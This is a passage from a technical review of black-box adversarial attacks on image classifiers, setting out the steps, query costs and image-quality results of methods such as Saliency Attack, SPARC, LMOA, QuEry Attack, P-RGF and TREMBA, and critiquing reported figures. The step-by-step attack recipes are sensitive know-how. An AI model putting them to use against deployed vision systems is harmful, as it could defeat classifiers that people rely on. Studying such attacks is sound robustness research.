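| PQP | Yes | 98.6% | 1,593 | 0.989 | 39.8 dB |
| NES | No | 100% | 1,495 | 0.880 | 27.6 dB |
| PQP | No | 98.6% | 1,585 | 0.990 | 39.8 dB |

Without rounding, NES and PQP need about the same number of queries, but NES damages the image far more. PQP needs fewer queries than the two finite-difference attacks, but its SSIM is about the same as theirs and its PSNR is lower than either's.

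In a second test, Gragnaniello and colleagues isolated the effect of location by varying only the share of pixels that PQP could choose from. They attacked a face-recognition network that returns 512 features for each 112 by 112 pixel image. The attack had to bring these features close to those of another person, again with SSIM above 0.95.

| Pixels eligible | Success | Mean queries | SSIM | PSNR |
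|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% with the smallest gradient | 98.0% | 18,348 | 0.981 | 37.7 dB |
| 66% with the smallest gradient | 94.2% | 13,265 | 0.976 | 38.6 dB |
| All | 72.0% | 10,636 | 0.968 | 39.4 dB |

SSIM and PSNR move in opposite directions here. A tighter restriction on location lets the attack make a larger total change while reducing SSIM less. Gragnaniello and colleagues warn that the figures in the last row may be too favourable, because the averages leave out the 28% of images on which the attack failed.

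They also argue that the pixels that hide noise best are often the ones that most influence the classifier, because its decision depends on edges and key features. The success rates don't establish this. An attack fails here when its SSIM falls below the allowed minimum, so choosing pixels that reduce SSIM less raises the success rate even if those pixels have no special influence on the classifier. The 33% version also used more queries than the 66% version, though it probably used some of the extra queries on harder images.

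A run that required only a PSNR above 30 dB, with no limit on SSIM, gives better evidence that choosing where to alter the image preserves its quality. With the stricter of two matching thresholds, PQP succeeded on 99.6% of images with 30,967 queries and an SSIM of 0.965. Finite differences in random groups succeeded on 98.4% with 27,410 queries and an SSIM of 0.878. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so their averages can be compared fairly, and PQP used 13% more queries but kept SSIM much higher. However, PQP is designed to preserve SSIM, and it did worse than the other attack on BRISQUE, a no-reference measure.

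### Saliency Attack: the main object first

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, look for the regions that matter to the classifier. A white-box attacker could find these from the gradient. Dai and colleagues approximate them with a separate network that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture. This network sees only the image, so it takes no queries, but it also has no information about the classifier. The attack uses queries to find out which parts of the object matter:

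1. Give every pixel a saliency score between 0 and 1, and allow changes only where the score is at least 0.1.
2. Divide the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For each block that overlaps the object, query the image once with +ε added to the overlap and once with −ε.
3. Apply the change that helps most, then split its block into four. Try reversing the sign in each quarter, keep the best improvement and split again, down to single pixels if necessary.
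4. When no smaller block helps, go back and try the next-best block.
5. If the image still isn't adversarial, start again with smaller blocks.

Unlike Square Attack, Saliency Attack adds changes block by block and leaves the rest of the image untouched. The first ranking of the blocks takes up to 512 queries for a 256 by 256 image, which has 256 blocks.

Dai and colleagues measure how visible the changes to an image are with most apparent distortion (MAD), where lower scores mean less visible damage. MAD scores faint distortions by their visible differences from the original, and heavy ones by comparing the overall appearance of the two images. They chose it because a 2019 study had found it closer to human ratings than other measures. After looking at sample images, they treated a MAD of 30 or less as imperceptible.

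The table gives results for attacks on Inception-v3 using 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. "Object only" means an existing attack confined to the salient region.

| Attack | Success | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | Pixels changed | Mean L2 | Mean MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 25.4 | 57.7 |
| Square Attack, object only | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 14.6 | 38.7 |
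| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% | 22.2 | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious, object only | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 13.5 | 45.4 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 3.6 | 12.6 |

Confining Parsimonious to the object lowers its average MAD but slightly reduces the share of images below the threshold, so confinement alone is not enough to hide the attack. A further test on 1,000 images shows that most of Saliency Attack's advantage comes from the block search.

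| Where the block search could alter the image | Success | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | Mean queries | Mean MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main object | 93.6% | 86.2% | 1,958 | 12.9 |
| The whole image | 95.5% | 79.6% | 2,563 | 16.4 |
| Everything except the object | 78.2% | 57.0% | 3,128 | 21.6 |

Even without the object detector, the block search succeeds with imperceptible changes on 79.6% of images. The detector raises this by 6.6 percentage points and cuts queries by about a quarter, but lowers total success by 1.9 points. Backgrounds are a poor place to attack, whatever their texture, because the classifier depends on them less and the attack has to change more pixels to succeed.

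Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the block search takes more queries than attacks that alter the whole image. Its average of about 2,000 queries is roughly ten times Square Attack's 197 in the original test on Inception-v3. But the smaller changes were harder for software to detect. A detector trained on all seven attacks in the study caught 85.4% of Square Attack's images and 50.4% of Saliency Attack's, about the rate expected from guessing.

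### SPARC: a tint for each superpixel

The edges of a square block may cut across a smooth surface. A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so its outline usually follows edges in the picture. If an attack tints a whole superpixel evenly, the texture inside it survives, and the jump in colour usually falls along an existing edge, where masking is strongest.

Several attacks use this idea. Square Attack's relative, the Superpixel Attack, is one, and M-SAI-FGM, from 2020, is another, though it builds its perturbation on a substitute model. Ho, Nguyen and Le, in *SPARC*, presented in April 2026, add a ranking of superpixels by their importance to the attacked classifier. The untargeted version has four steps:

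1. Divide the image into superpixels with QuickShift, a standard segmentation algorithm.
2. Hide a random selection of superpixels, query the result, and repeat with other selections. A superpixel's importance is the average score of the original class over the queries in which that superpixel was visible.
3. Share out an L1 budget of 20 in proportion to importance. The L1 norm is the sum of all the absolute changes, and each superpixel's share is spread evenly over its pixels. Apply the changes in groups of about 5% of the superpixels, most important first, until the label changes.
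4. If the label survives, make stronger changes to the most important 5%, within an L2 budget of 20.

The targeted version has an L1 budget of 100 and finds its changes differently. It subtracts the original image from each of several images of the target class, and uses the differences and their negatives as candidate directions. The attacker therefore needs images of the target class, which SimBA and Square Attack do not require.

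Ho and colleagues tested both versions on Inception-v3 with 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of the images, with a mean of 72 queries and a mean L2 norm of 2.622. The targeted attack succeeded on 65.7%, with 1,614 queries and a norm of 0.482. These counts include the masking queries, so the untargeted attack must use fewer than 72 masks per image on average to rank its superpixels.

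SPARC's 99.6% success rate is about 5 percentage points higher than Saliency Attack's, which was 94.8% with a budget of 30,000 queries. Ho and colleagues compare the 99.6% with 87.5%, a gap of about 12 points, but the 87.5% counts only the images on which Saliency Attack succeeded with a MAD of 30 or less under the same budget. They report no MAD scores for their own images.

### Where the baseline figures come from

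SPARC's main comparison covers five other attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted queries | Untargeted L2 | Untargeted success | Targeted queries | Targeted L2 | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 997 | 3.957 | 96.5% | 5,075 | 8.422 | 63.4% |
| SimBA | 1,433 | 3.958 | 99.0% | 5,762 | 8.424 | 74.4% |
| EigenBA | 383 | 3.622 | 98.6% | 2,730 | 7.926 | 80.6% |
| Square Attack | 1,100 | 5.0 | 92.9% | 16,746 | 3.0 | 78.0% |
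| BABIES | 1,907 | 5.0 | 87.9% | 9,429 | 12.0 | 99.2% |
| SPARC | 72 | 2.622 | 99.6% | 1,614 | 0.482 | 65.7% |

The first three rows match results in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020), except for SimBA's targeted success rate. That rate is 77.4% in the paper, so two digits may have been swapped in copying. The paper introduced EigenBA, a version of SimBA that takes its directions from a substitute model. The norms are means measured over successful attacks.

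The larger problem is that Zhou and colleagues obtained these figures on ResNet-50, while SPARC's experiments use Inception-v3. The conference version of the EigenBA paper, *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black Box Models* (Zhou, 2022), reports untargeted results for Inception-v3, where all three attacks do worse.

| Attack | Mean queries, Inception-v3 | Mean L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 1,710 | 6.916 | 86.5% |
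| SimBA | 2,541 | 5.906 | 86.7% |
| EigenBA | 968 | 4.629 | 95.7% |

This error makes SPARC look worse than it should. EigenBA needs about five times as many queries as SPARC in the published table, but 13 times as many when both attack the same type of network.

The round numbers are caps on the L2 norm. Square Attack's untargeted row repeats its original result on Inception-v3, where the cap was 5.0. For BABIES, Tran and colleagues set caps of 5.0 for untargeted attacks and 12.0 for targeted attacks on the same model. Both attacks keep their perturbations at or near the cap, so a measured mean would probably be only slightly lower. SPARC's 2.622 is an average, which individual images can exceed. Its second phase has an L2 budget of 20, so on difficult images SPARC may use up to four times the norm allowed to Square Attack. The 99.6% and 92.9% success rates therefore come from tests with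 very different limits.

Square Attack's targeted norm of 3.0 is probably a mistake. An earlier BABIES paper, *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attack via Exploiting Loss Smoothness* (Tran, Lu and Zhang, 2021), reports a mean norm of 11.9 for targeted Square Attack on the same type of network, with 15,211 queries and 95.0% success. The attack is unlikely to have reached a chosen class on 78% of images with a norm of 3, because a norm of 5 was not always enough to reach any wrong class. The later BABIES paper uses 3 as BABIES's step size for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, which may be where the value came from.

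### Why are the targeted changes smaller?

Targeted attacks normally leave larger perturbations than untargeted ones. For Parsimonious, SimBA and EigenBA, the targeted norm is about twice the untargeted norm, but for SPARC it is less than a fifth of the untargeted norm. SPARC's targeted norm of 0.482 is also close to the 0.373 for an untargeted white-box attack on Inception-v3 in the ZOO experiments.

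Averaging over successes could produce such a reversal if the targeted attack succeeds only on easy images. Ho and colleagues don't state which images their means cover. Suppose they cover successes only, and that the untargeted attack could match the norm of 0.482 on the 657 images where the targeted one succeeded. The other 339 untargeted successes would then need an average norm of

(996 × 2.622 − 657 × 0.482) / 339 ≈ 6.8

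to bring the overall mean up to 2.622. This is possible under an L2 budget of 20, but it would make the remaining images 14 times as costly as the easy ones. Parsimonious failed on a similar share of targeted attacks, 36.6% compared with SPARC's 34.3%, and its norm still doubled. If SPARC's mean covers all the images, the successful ones still averaged at most 0.482/0.657, or 0.73. Selection probably contributes to the gap, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

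The two search procedures may explain more of it. If an attack changes n values by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change is its L1 norm divided by √n, so a fixed L1 budget gives a smaller L2 norm when the change covers more of the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L1 norm of 100 and an L2 norm of 0.482 correspond to a faint change spread over about 43,000 values, or 16% of the image, which is plausible for a group of superpixels. An L1 norm of 20 and an L2 norm of 2.622 would mean a change to only 58 values, or about 19 pixels, far fewer than in an ordinary superpixel. Many untargeted attacks must therefore have gone well beyond the first budget, presumably in the second phase, unless Ho and colleagues apply the budget to each superpixel separately or scale the pixel values differently.

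The targeted perturbations may also be too faint to be preserved in an ordinary image file. A perturbation with a norm of 0.482, spread over 43,000 values, changes each value by about 0.6 of a brightness level, and rounding to 8 bits would alter or erase much of that. Ho and colleagues don't mention rounding their images before querying.

Every successful targeted example is also a successful untargeted one, so the targeted results show that much smaller untargeted perturbations exist for at least 657 images. Running the targeted search towards the highest-scoring wrong class would test how much of the untargeted perturbation is unnecessary and how many extra queries it takes to remove the excess.

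## LMOA and QuEry Attack: making visibility one of the goals of the search

PQP, Saliency Attack and SPARC reduce visible damage by choosing where to alter the image. An attack can also include the perturbation's size in the quantity it minimises. LMOA and QuEry Attack both do this with an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, or generation, the algorithm combines and randomly alters a population of candidate images, queries the classifier with the results and keeps the best for the next round. LMOA keeps perturbations fairly small but uses 10,000 queries on every image. QuEry Attack needs far fewer queries, but its penalty on perturbation size probably has almost no effect.

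### Bound, penalty or separate goal

Write f(δ) for the true class's confidence after the attacker adds the perturbation δ. The attacker can handle visibility in three ways:

- **Hard bound:** minimise f(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- **Penalty:** minimise f(δ) + λ‖δ‖, where the weight λ sets how much confidence one unit of perturbation is worth.
- **Separate goals:** minimise f(δ) and ‖δ‖ side by side, without merging them into one number.

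With separate goals, usually no single image is best on both, so the search compares candidates by dominance. One image dominates another if it is no worse on either goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of images that no other image dominates.

| Candidate | Confidence in true class | L2 size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | On the front |
| B | 0.60 | 3 | On the front |
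| C | 0.65 | 4 | Dominated by B |
| D | 0.10 | 5 | On the front |

Suppose the classifier gets D wrong. It still gets A, B and C right, because the true class has a probability above one half in each. Two of the three images on the front are therefore failed attacks.

A hard bound of 3 rules out C and D and selects B, but a penalty can never select B. D has the lowest total when λ is below 0.2, and A does when λ is above 0.2. B lies above the straight line from A to D, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point that lies above a line between two other points on the front.

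Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, were the first to search for adversarial examples with separate goals. They used MOEA/D, which solves many weighted versions of the problem at once. It scores each candidate by its largest weighted gap from the best value on either goal, rather than by a sum. With weights of 0.8 on confidence and 0.2 on size, the largest gaps are 0.64 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.80 for D, so B is best because its gap is the smallest. The starting population also includes the unaltered image, which is useless as an attack but stays on the front throughout because nothing can dominate an image with zero perturbation.

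### LMOA: 50 compromises for each image

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, designed LMOA for ImageNet-sized images. They state three goals: low confidence in the true class, few changed pixels and a small L2 norm. The search uses only confidence and the L2 norm. They argue that the L2 norm and the number of changed pixels often agree, and they chose an algorithm that favours perturbations that are mostly zeros.

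1. Pass the image through SqueezeNet, a small substitute model, and compute an attention map of the regions that support its prediction. Allow changes only where the map is not zero. This takes no queries.
2. Create 50 random perturbations and multiply them by 0.2, so that the search starts close to the original.
3. Store each perturbation as a list of on-off switches, one per colour value, and a list of amounts. Train two small networks to compress these lists, using the non-dominated perturbations found so far, and create new perturbations partly in the compressed form.
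4. Query the new images, pool them with the old ones and keep 50. Non-dominated images come first, with a preference for sparsely populated parts of the front.
5. After 200 generations, take the images that fool the classifier and return the one with the smallest L1 norm.

Fifty images over 200 generations make 10,000 queries. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images.

| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean L2 | Queries |
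|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | LMOA | 77.1% | 0% | 3.96 | 10,000 |
| ResNet-101 | ZOO | 77.1% | 10.0% | 4.82 | 264,170 |
| Inception-v3 | LMOA | 78.4% | 0% | 4.06 | 10,000 |
| Inception-v3 | ZOO | 78.4% | 12.0% | 7.51 | 223,143 |

LMOA fooled both classifiers on every image, but ZOO did unusually badly in this comparison, with a mean perturbation norm on Inception-v3 about six times that in its original paper. SimBA is a more demanding comparison because, on ResNet-50, a similar but smaller network, its perturbations were about the same average size as LMOA's and took only a sixth as many queries. Some of LMOA's queries come after its first success, but the LMOA paper doesn't report when that occurs. Apart from the L2 norm, the paper's only evidence of image quality is sample pictures.

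LMOA also attacked images that the classifier already misclassified, which were about a fifth of the total. Inception-v3 mistook one vulture for a kite with 15.3% confidence, and LMOA raised that confidence to 71.0%. The original image already met the attack's goal without any perturbation, so the result after 10,000 queries was worse than the original. If the mean norm includes the images that were already misclassified, it overstates how much change the attack needed.

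There is little evidence for LMOA's individual parts. Wang, Yin and colleagues tested the attention map on one image and compared their search algorithm with two older ones on two images. In a larger test of 30 images, LMOA made both ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 misclassify all of them, while the method of Suzuki and colleagues failed on two images with ResNet-101 and five with Inception-v3.

### QuEry Attack: a penalty inside a bound

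Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, combine a penalty with a hard bound. QuEry Attack minimises

margin(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with the margin computed on logits and λ = 1. It borrows its stripes and squares from Square Attack. The search starts with 70 copies of the image, each with its own random stripes. In every generation it keeps the best copy, swaps stretches of pixels between other good copies and adds squares. It stops at the first image that the classifier gets wrong.

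Lapid and colleagues added the penalty to favour images closer to the original, because most of their adversarial examples lay at the edge of the bound. The way the attack builds candidates makes this almost impossible. If the stripes cover the whole image, every value in the perturbation starts at +ε or −ε. Swapping pixels only moves these values between candidates, and adding a square sets them to +ε or −ε again. Every perturbation with d values therefore has an L2 norm of ε√d, apart from small differences where pixels reach pure black or white. The penalty adds nearly the same number to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The paper's pseudocode can also be read as adding only one stripe per channel, which would allow the penalty to affect the ranking, but that reading is hard to reconcile with how often the first image tried was enough.

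If the candidates' perturbations did differ in size, a weight of 1 would penalize the larger ones very heavily. On a 224 by 224 image with ε = 6/255, the full perturbation has a norm of 9.1. A successful image with a margin of −1 would score 8.1, which is worse than the score of 8 for an unaltered image with a margin of 8.

The main ImageNet tests used 200 correctly classified images and a cap of 84,000 queries.

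| Bound | Classifier | QuEry Attack success | Median queries | Square Attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | Inception-v3 | 100% | 22 | 95.5% | 32 |
| 12/255 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 26 |
| 12/255 | VGG-16-BN | 100% | 1 | 100% | 5 |
| 6/255 | Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| 6/255 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| 6/255 | VGG-16-BN | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |

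At 12/255, all three median query counts for QuEry Attack are below 70, so random stripes fooled the classifier on at least half of the images before evolution began. These medians are almost identical to those in Square Attack's original paper, which used the same three networks and a slightly looser bound. QuEry Attack's lead in the table may therefore come from how Lapid and colleagues ran Square Attack. At 6/255, QuEry Attack relies more on evolution, and the two attacks perform about equally.

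The paper describes image damage only by ε. Changing every RGB value in a 224 by 224 image by 12/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 18.3, more than four times LMOA's average.

### QTRL: success first, similarity later

*Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes both attack success and visual quality in the reward. Its attack, QTRL, is score-based because it reads class probabilities. It trains an agent to alter a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels. In the first phase, the agent is rewarded for raising the probability of the strongest wrong class and gets a bonus for success. The second phase adds a reward for high SSIM and a penalty when SSIM falls below a threshold. Splitting the training gave higher success and SSIM than using either reward alone throughout.

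On CIFAR-10, QTRL succeeded on more than 99% of images with an average of four to six queries, but SSIM averaged only 0.765 on one network and 0.738 on the other. BruSLeAttack reached an SSIM of 0.876 on a different CIFAR-10 classifier while recolouring ten whole pixels. QTRL's decoder may cause some of the damage, since it doesn't reproduce even an unaltered image exactly.

The query average also leaves out training, during which the agent queries the attacked classifier at every step. The paper divides the number of training queries by the number saved per image to find how many images it takes to make up for the training. If training took a million queries and saved 295 per image, that would be about 3,400 images.

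### The same problem with two goals and with a limit

In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to many different images. They first formulate the problem with two goals, high misclassification and low mean squared error, and then with only the goal of high misclassification, under a limit on visibility.

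The two-goal version keeps both faint patterns that rarely fool the classifier and obvious ones that almost always do. A limit on visibility removes the obvious patterns and leaves a smaller region to search, but making a pattern fainter than the limit requires doesn't improve its score. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues prefer the limit, partly because weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front.

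They rely on *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)* (2024) to compare the two versions, rather than running them against each other. Its results favour the version with a limit. The 2026 paper reports this result correctly in one place and reverses it in another.

Their own attack turns the limit into a soft one:

fitness = misclassification rate − λ · max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε).

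ε shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. The final norm was about 40, slightly above the limit, which a hard bound would not have allowed. The search also had to stop carrying over the best pattern automatically, because a large pattern from the first generation ranked first for the whole run.

The attack lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%, with a mean squared error below 50 on the 0-to-255 scale (a PSNR above 31 dB). The 2024 attack needed 1,408 generations to reach 44.6%, with an error of 393.59 (22 dB). The new version also changed the number format, the mutation and the schedules, so the improvement can't be credited to the soft limit alone.

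With 50 candidates, 64 images and 64 generations, the search takes about 205,000 queries. The attacker can then add the pattern to any number of images without further queries, but the pattern fails on many of them.

### What a population costs

LMOA maintains 50 candidates, although an attacker needs only one adversarial image. Its Pareto front represents a trade-off between perturbation size and confidence, but an attacker who only wants a wrong label has little use for lower confidence once the label has changed. Minimizing queries is not one of LMOA's goals, though it matters to the attacker.

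SA-MOO, the attack in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023), keeps a population of only two images and redefines dominance. An adversarial image always dominates one that is not adversarial. If both images are adversarial, the one whose perturbation has the smaller L2 norm dominates, and if neither is, the one with the lower loss dominates.

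They tested this rule against ordinary dominance on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with and without a defence that adds random noise. Within 1,000 queries, targeted attacks succeeded on 83.3% and 86.5% of attempts under the new rule, but on only 8.4% and 9.0% under ordinary dominance. Ordinary dominance keeps a faint perturbation even when it has made no progress, and this can fill one of the two places in a population of two. In untargeted attacks the success rates were close, but the new rule roughly halved the L2 norm. Removing the step that combines the two candidates made no measurable difference.

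Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024), in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, compared single-goal and multi-goal evolutionary attacks on five ImageNet classifiers. The single-goal version was the fastest, while a two-goal version based on the standard NSGA-II algorithm changed fewer pixels. Moving the changed pixels back towards their original colours after the attack, as long as the label stayed wrong, further reduced the visible damage. An attacker can therefore first find any image that fools the classifier, then use the remaining queries to make its changes less visible.

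### Hypervolume: a front as one number

A front is more useful for seeing how confidence falls as the perturbation grows. Researchers often compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, which for two goals is the area that the front dominates, up to a chosen reference point.

Take the front A, B, D from the example, with a reference point at confidence 1 and size 6. Between sizes 1 and 3, A dominates a strip 0.1 high. Between 3 and 5, B dominates a strip 0.4 high, and between 5 and 6, D dominates one 0.9 high. The hypervolume is

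2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.9.

A front with only one image, at confidence 0.55 and size 1, has a hypervolume of 5 × 0.45 = 2.25. This is higher than the hypervolume of the front with D, although the classifier still gets the single image right. The ranking also depends on the reference point. If it moves from size 6 to size 10, the front with D scores 5.5 and the single image 4.05.

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, use a related number to compare classifiers instead of attacks. They run a white-box attack at ten perturbation sizes, record the lowest margin at each and measure the area under the resulting curve, so a larger area suggests a more robust classifier. When they removed synthetic images from one classifier's training data, its accuracy under an L-infinity attack fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, but the area rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute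 this to overconfidence, since large margins on the images the classifier still gets right can outweigh the additional errors. The same ten attacks also give the accuracy at each perturbation size, which would reveal those errors without further computation.

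## P-RGF, TREMBA and MCG: saving queries with a substitute model

LMOA uses a substitute model to choose where in the image to search, and GreedyPixel uses one to decide the order in which it tries pixels. P-RGF, TREMBA and MCG derive the perturbation itself partly from a substitute. In published tests, this often cut the number of queries by half or more at the same perturbation bound, without lowering the success rate. The reduction depends on how closely the substitute matches the attacked classifier, and the query count does not include the work of preparing the substitute.

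### Why gradients of different classifiers partly align

Two classifiers trained on the same photographs have to give mostly the same answers on them, even if their internal structures differ. Their decision boundaries (the surfaces where the top class changes) therefore tend to lie in similar places near a typical photograph. The margin changes fastest perpendicular to a nearby boundary, so classifiers with similar boundaries tend to have similar gradients.

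*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites one study that found that the decision boundaries of different classifiers line up well, and another that found that classifiers share many of the directions that lead to adversarial examples. A third study derived a lower bound on how often adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, based partly on how similar the models' gradients are.

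A substitute gradient is useful even when it only weakly matches the target model's gradient. Two random directions in the 268,203 dimensions of an Inception-v3 image typically have a cosine of about 0.002. Under the q/d rule for random probes, a substitute gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 is equivalent to 0.1² × 268,203, or about 2,700 probes, and the attacker gets it without any queries.

But a cosine of 0.1 is still an angle of 84 degrees, and an attacker needs queries to detect and correct the substitute's errors. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-50 substitute and tested the resulting images on other ImageNet classifiers. The images fooled WRN-50, a wider network of the same family, 36.6% of the time and Inception-v3 15.7% of the time.

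### P-RGF: how far to trust the substitute

P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), the attack in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, estimates the gradient from random directions, much as NES does, but tilts each direction towards the substitute's gradient:

u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w_i.

Here v is the substitute's gradient at the current image, scaled to unit length, w_i is a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker queries the image nudged along each of q such directions and averages the results in the usual way.

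The best weight depends on the alignment α, the cosine between v and the true gradient. Minimising the expected squared error of the estimate, after the best rescaling, gives

λ = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1)

for values of α² between 1/(d + 2q − 2) and (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). Below that range λ is 0, and above it λ is 1. With d = 268,203 and the 50 directions per step that the paper used, the formula gives these weights:

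| Alignment α | Weight λ |
|---|---|
| 0.0019 or less | 0 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 0.018 | 0.076 |
| 0.019 | 0.32 |
| 0.0192 or more | 1 |

The weight stays small for most of the range and then rises sharply. Once the cosine passes 0.0192, 50 random probes would add too little, so P-RGF skips them and steps along the substitute's gradient.

The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it with few queries. One query along v gives the slope in that direction, which is α times the length of the true gradient. To find the length, P-RGF measures the slope along ten random directions. The squared slope along a random unit direction is on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so the attack averages the ten squared slopes, multiplies by d and takes the square root. The length changes slowly, so P-RGF repeats this measurement only every ten steps. A step that relies wholly on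 the substitute therefore takes about three queries instead of more than 50.

The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-152 substitute, a cap of 10,000 queries and an L2 bound of √(0.001·d), which is 16.4 for Inception-v3. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks. "Coarse grid" means the random directions are 50 by 50 pixel patterns enlarged to full size, an idea taken from Bandits.

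| Directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Tilted, λ fixed at 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| Tilted, λ from the formula | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Random, coarse grid | 99.1%, 910 | 100%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| Tilted, coarse grid, λ from the formula | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

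The substitute saved 61% of the queries on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the substitute, 56% on VGG-16 and 43% on Inception-v3. On the coarse grid the savings fell to 46%, 33% and 29%, so the two kinds of advance knowledge partly overlap.

A fixed weight does worse because the alignment changes during a run. On Inception-v3, the substitute's gradient was most useful at the start and became less useful with each step, so the formula lowered λ. The easy early steps need few queries, while the later ones depend more on ordinary probing.

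### TREMBA: searching in a generator's code

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one image. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, object that such local information can mislead, and try to extract something more general from the substitute. Their attack, TREMBA, trains a generator in two halves. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the code z, and a decoder D turns the code into a perturbation:

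δ = ε · tanh(D(z)).

The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so any code produces a perturbation within the L-infinity bound. The attack then has three stages:

1. Train the generator until its perturbations fool the substitute. The training loss is the substitute's margin, and it keeps rewarding the generator down to −200, because perturbations that fool one model by a wide margin are more likely to fool others.
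2. Encode the new image, decode the result and query the attacked classifier. On some images this one query is enough.
3. Otherwise, run NES on the code. Add random noise to z, decode and query 20 variants, and move z along the estimated gradient.

For ImageNet, the code has 8 channels of 14 by 14 numbers, or 1,568 in all, compared with 150,528 values in the image. Random probes cover this smaller space far better, but that helps only if the space contains adversarial perturbations. AutoZOOM also searches in a code, but one trained only to reproduce images. When Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers, its untargeted success rate on VGG19 fell from 94.2% to 64.4%.

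The clearest gains came in targeted attacks. Huang and Zhang tried to get ImageNet photographs classified as a tench, a fish, with ε = 0.03125 and a cap of 50,000 queries. They used VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet together as the substitute model. The mean query counts include a penalty for each attack method that succeeded less often than the best one.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
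|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9%, 12,283 | 93.9%, 14,418 | 95.7%, 12,538 | 97.8%, 10,276 |
| P-RGF | 96.1%, 6,951 | 90.3%, 10,221 | 91.8%, 11,563 | 88.9%, 14,596 |
| P-RGF, started from a substitute's adversarial example | 98.1%, 2,262 | 93.6%, 6,309 | 94.7%, 7,263 | 91.6%, 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, 853 | 96.4%, 1,206 | 98.5%, 1,124 | 99.2%, 1,210 |

In untargeted attacks under the same bound, TREMBA succeeded on every image and needed mean query counts of 61 to 183, compared with 872 to 1,255 for NES. Raising ε to 0.05 cut TREMBA's means to between 8 and 27.

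The perturbations, enlarged tenfold, show features of the target class, such as fish scales for the tench and feathers for birds. Huang and Zhang believe that these features transfer between networks better than noise does. They report no SSIM or LPIPS scores, so it is unclear whether faint scales are easier to see than faint noise of the same strength.

### MCG: a generator that adapts to each image

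MCG (Meta Conditional Generator), the method of Yin and colleagues, adds a second kind of reuse. It learns from many past attacks, on the assumption that perturbations for different images have much in common. Its generator is a conditional flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into a perturbation suited to a given image. Preparation takes place entirely on the substitute:

1. Make a large set of adversarial perturbations with PGD and train the generator to imitate them.
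2. Draw 16 images. For each one, copy the generator and adjust the copy for four steps so that it fools the substitute on that image.
3. Move the shared generator a little towards the average of the 16 copies, then repeat with new images.

Writing φ for the shared generator's weights and φ_i for those of copy i, the third step is

φ ← φ + β · (1/n) · Σ (φ_i − φ),

with n = 16 and β = 0.0006. The result is a generator that may not be the best for any one image but that a few steps can adapt to a new one. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning.

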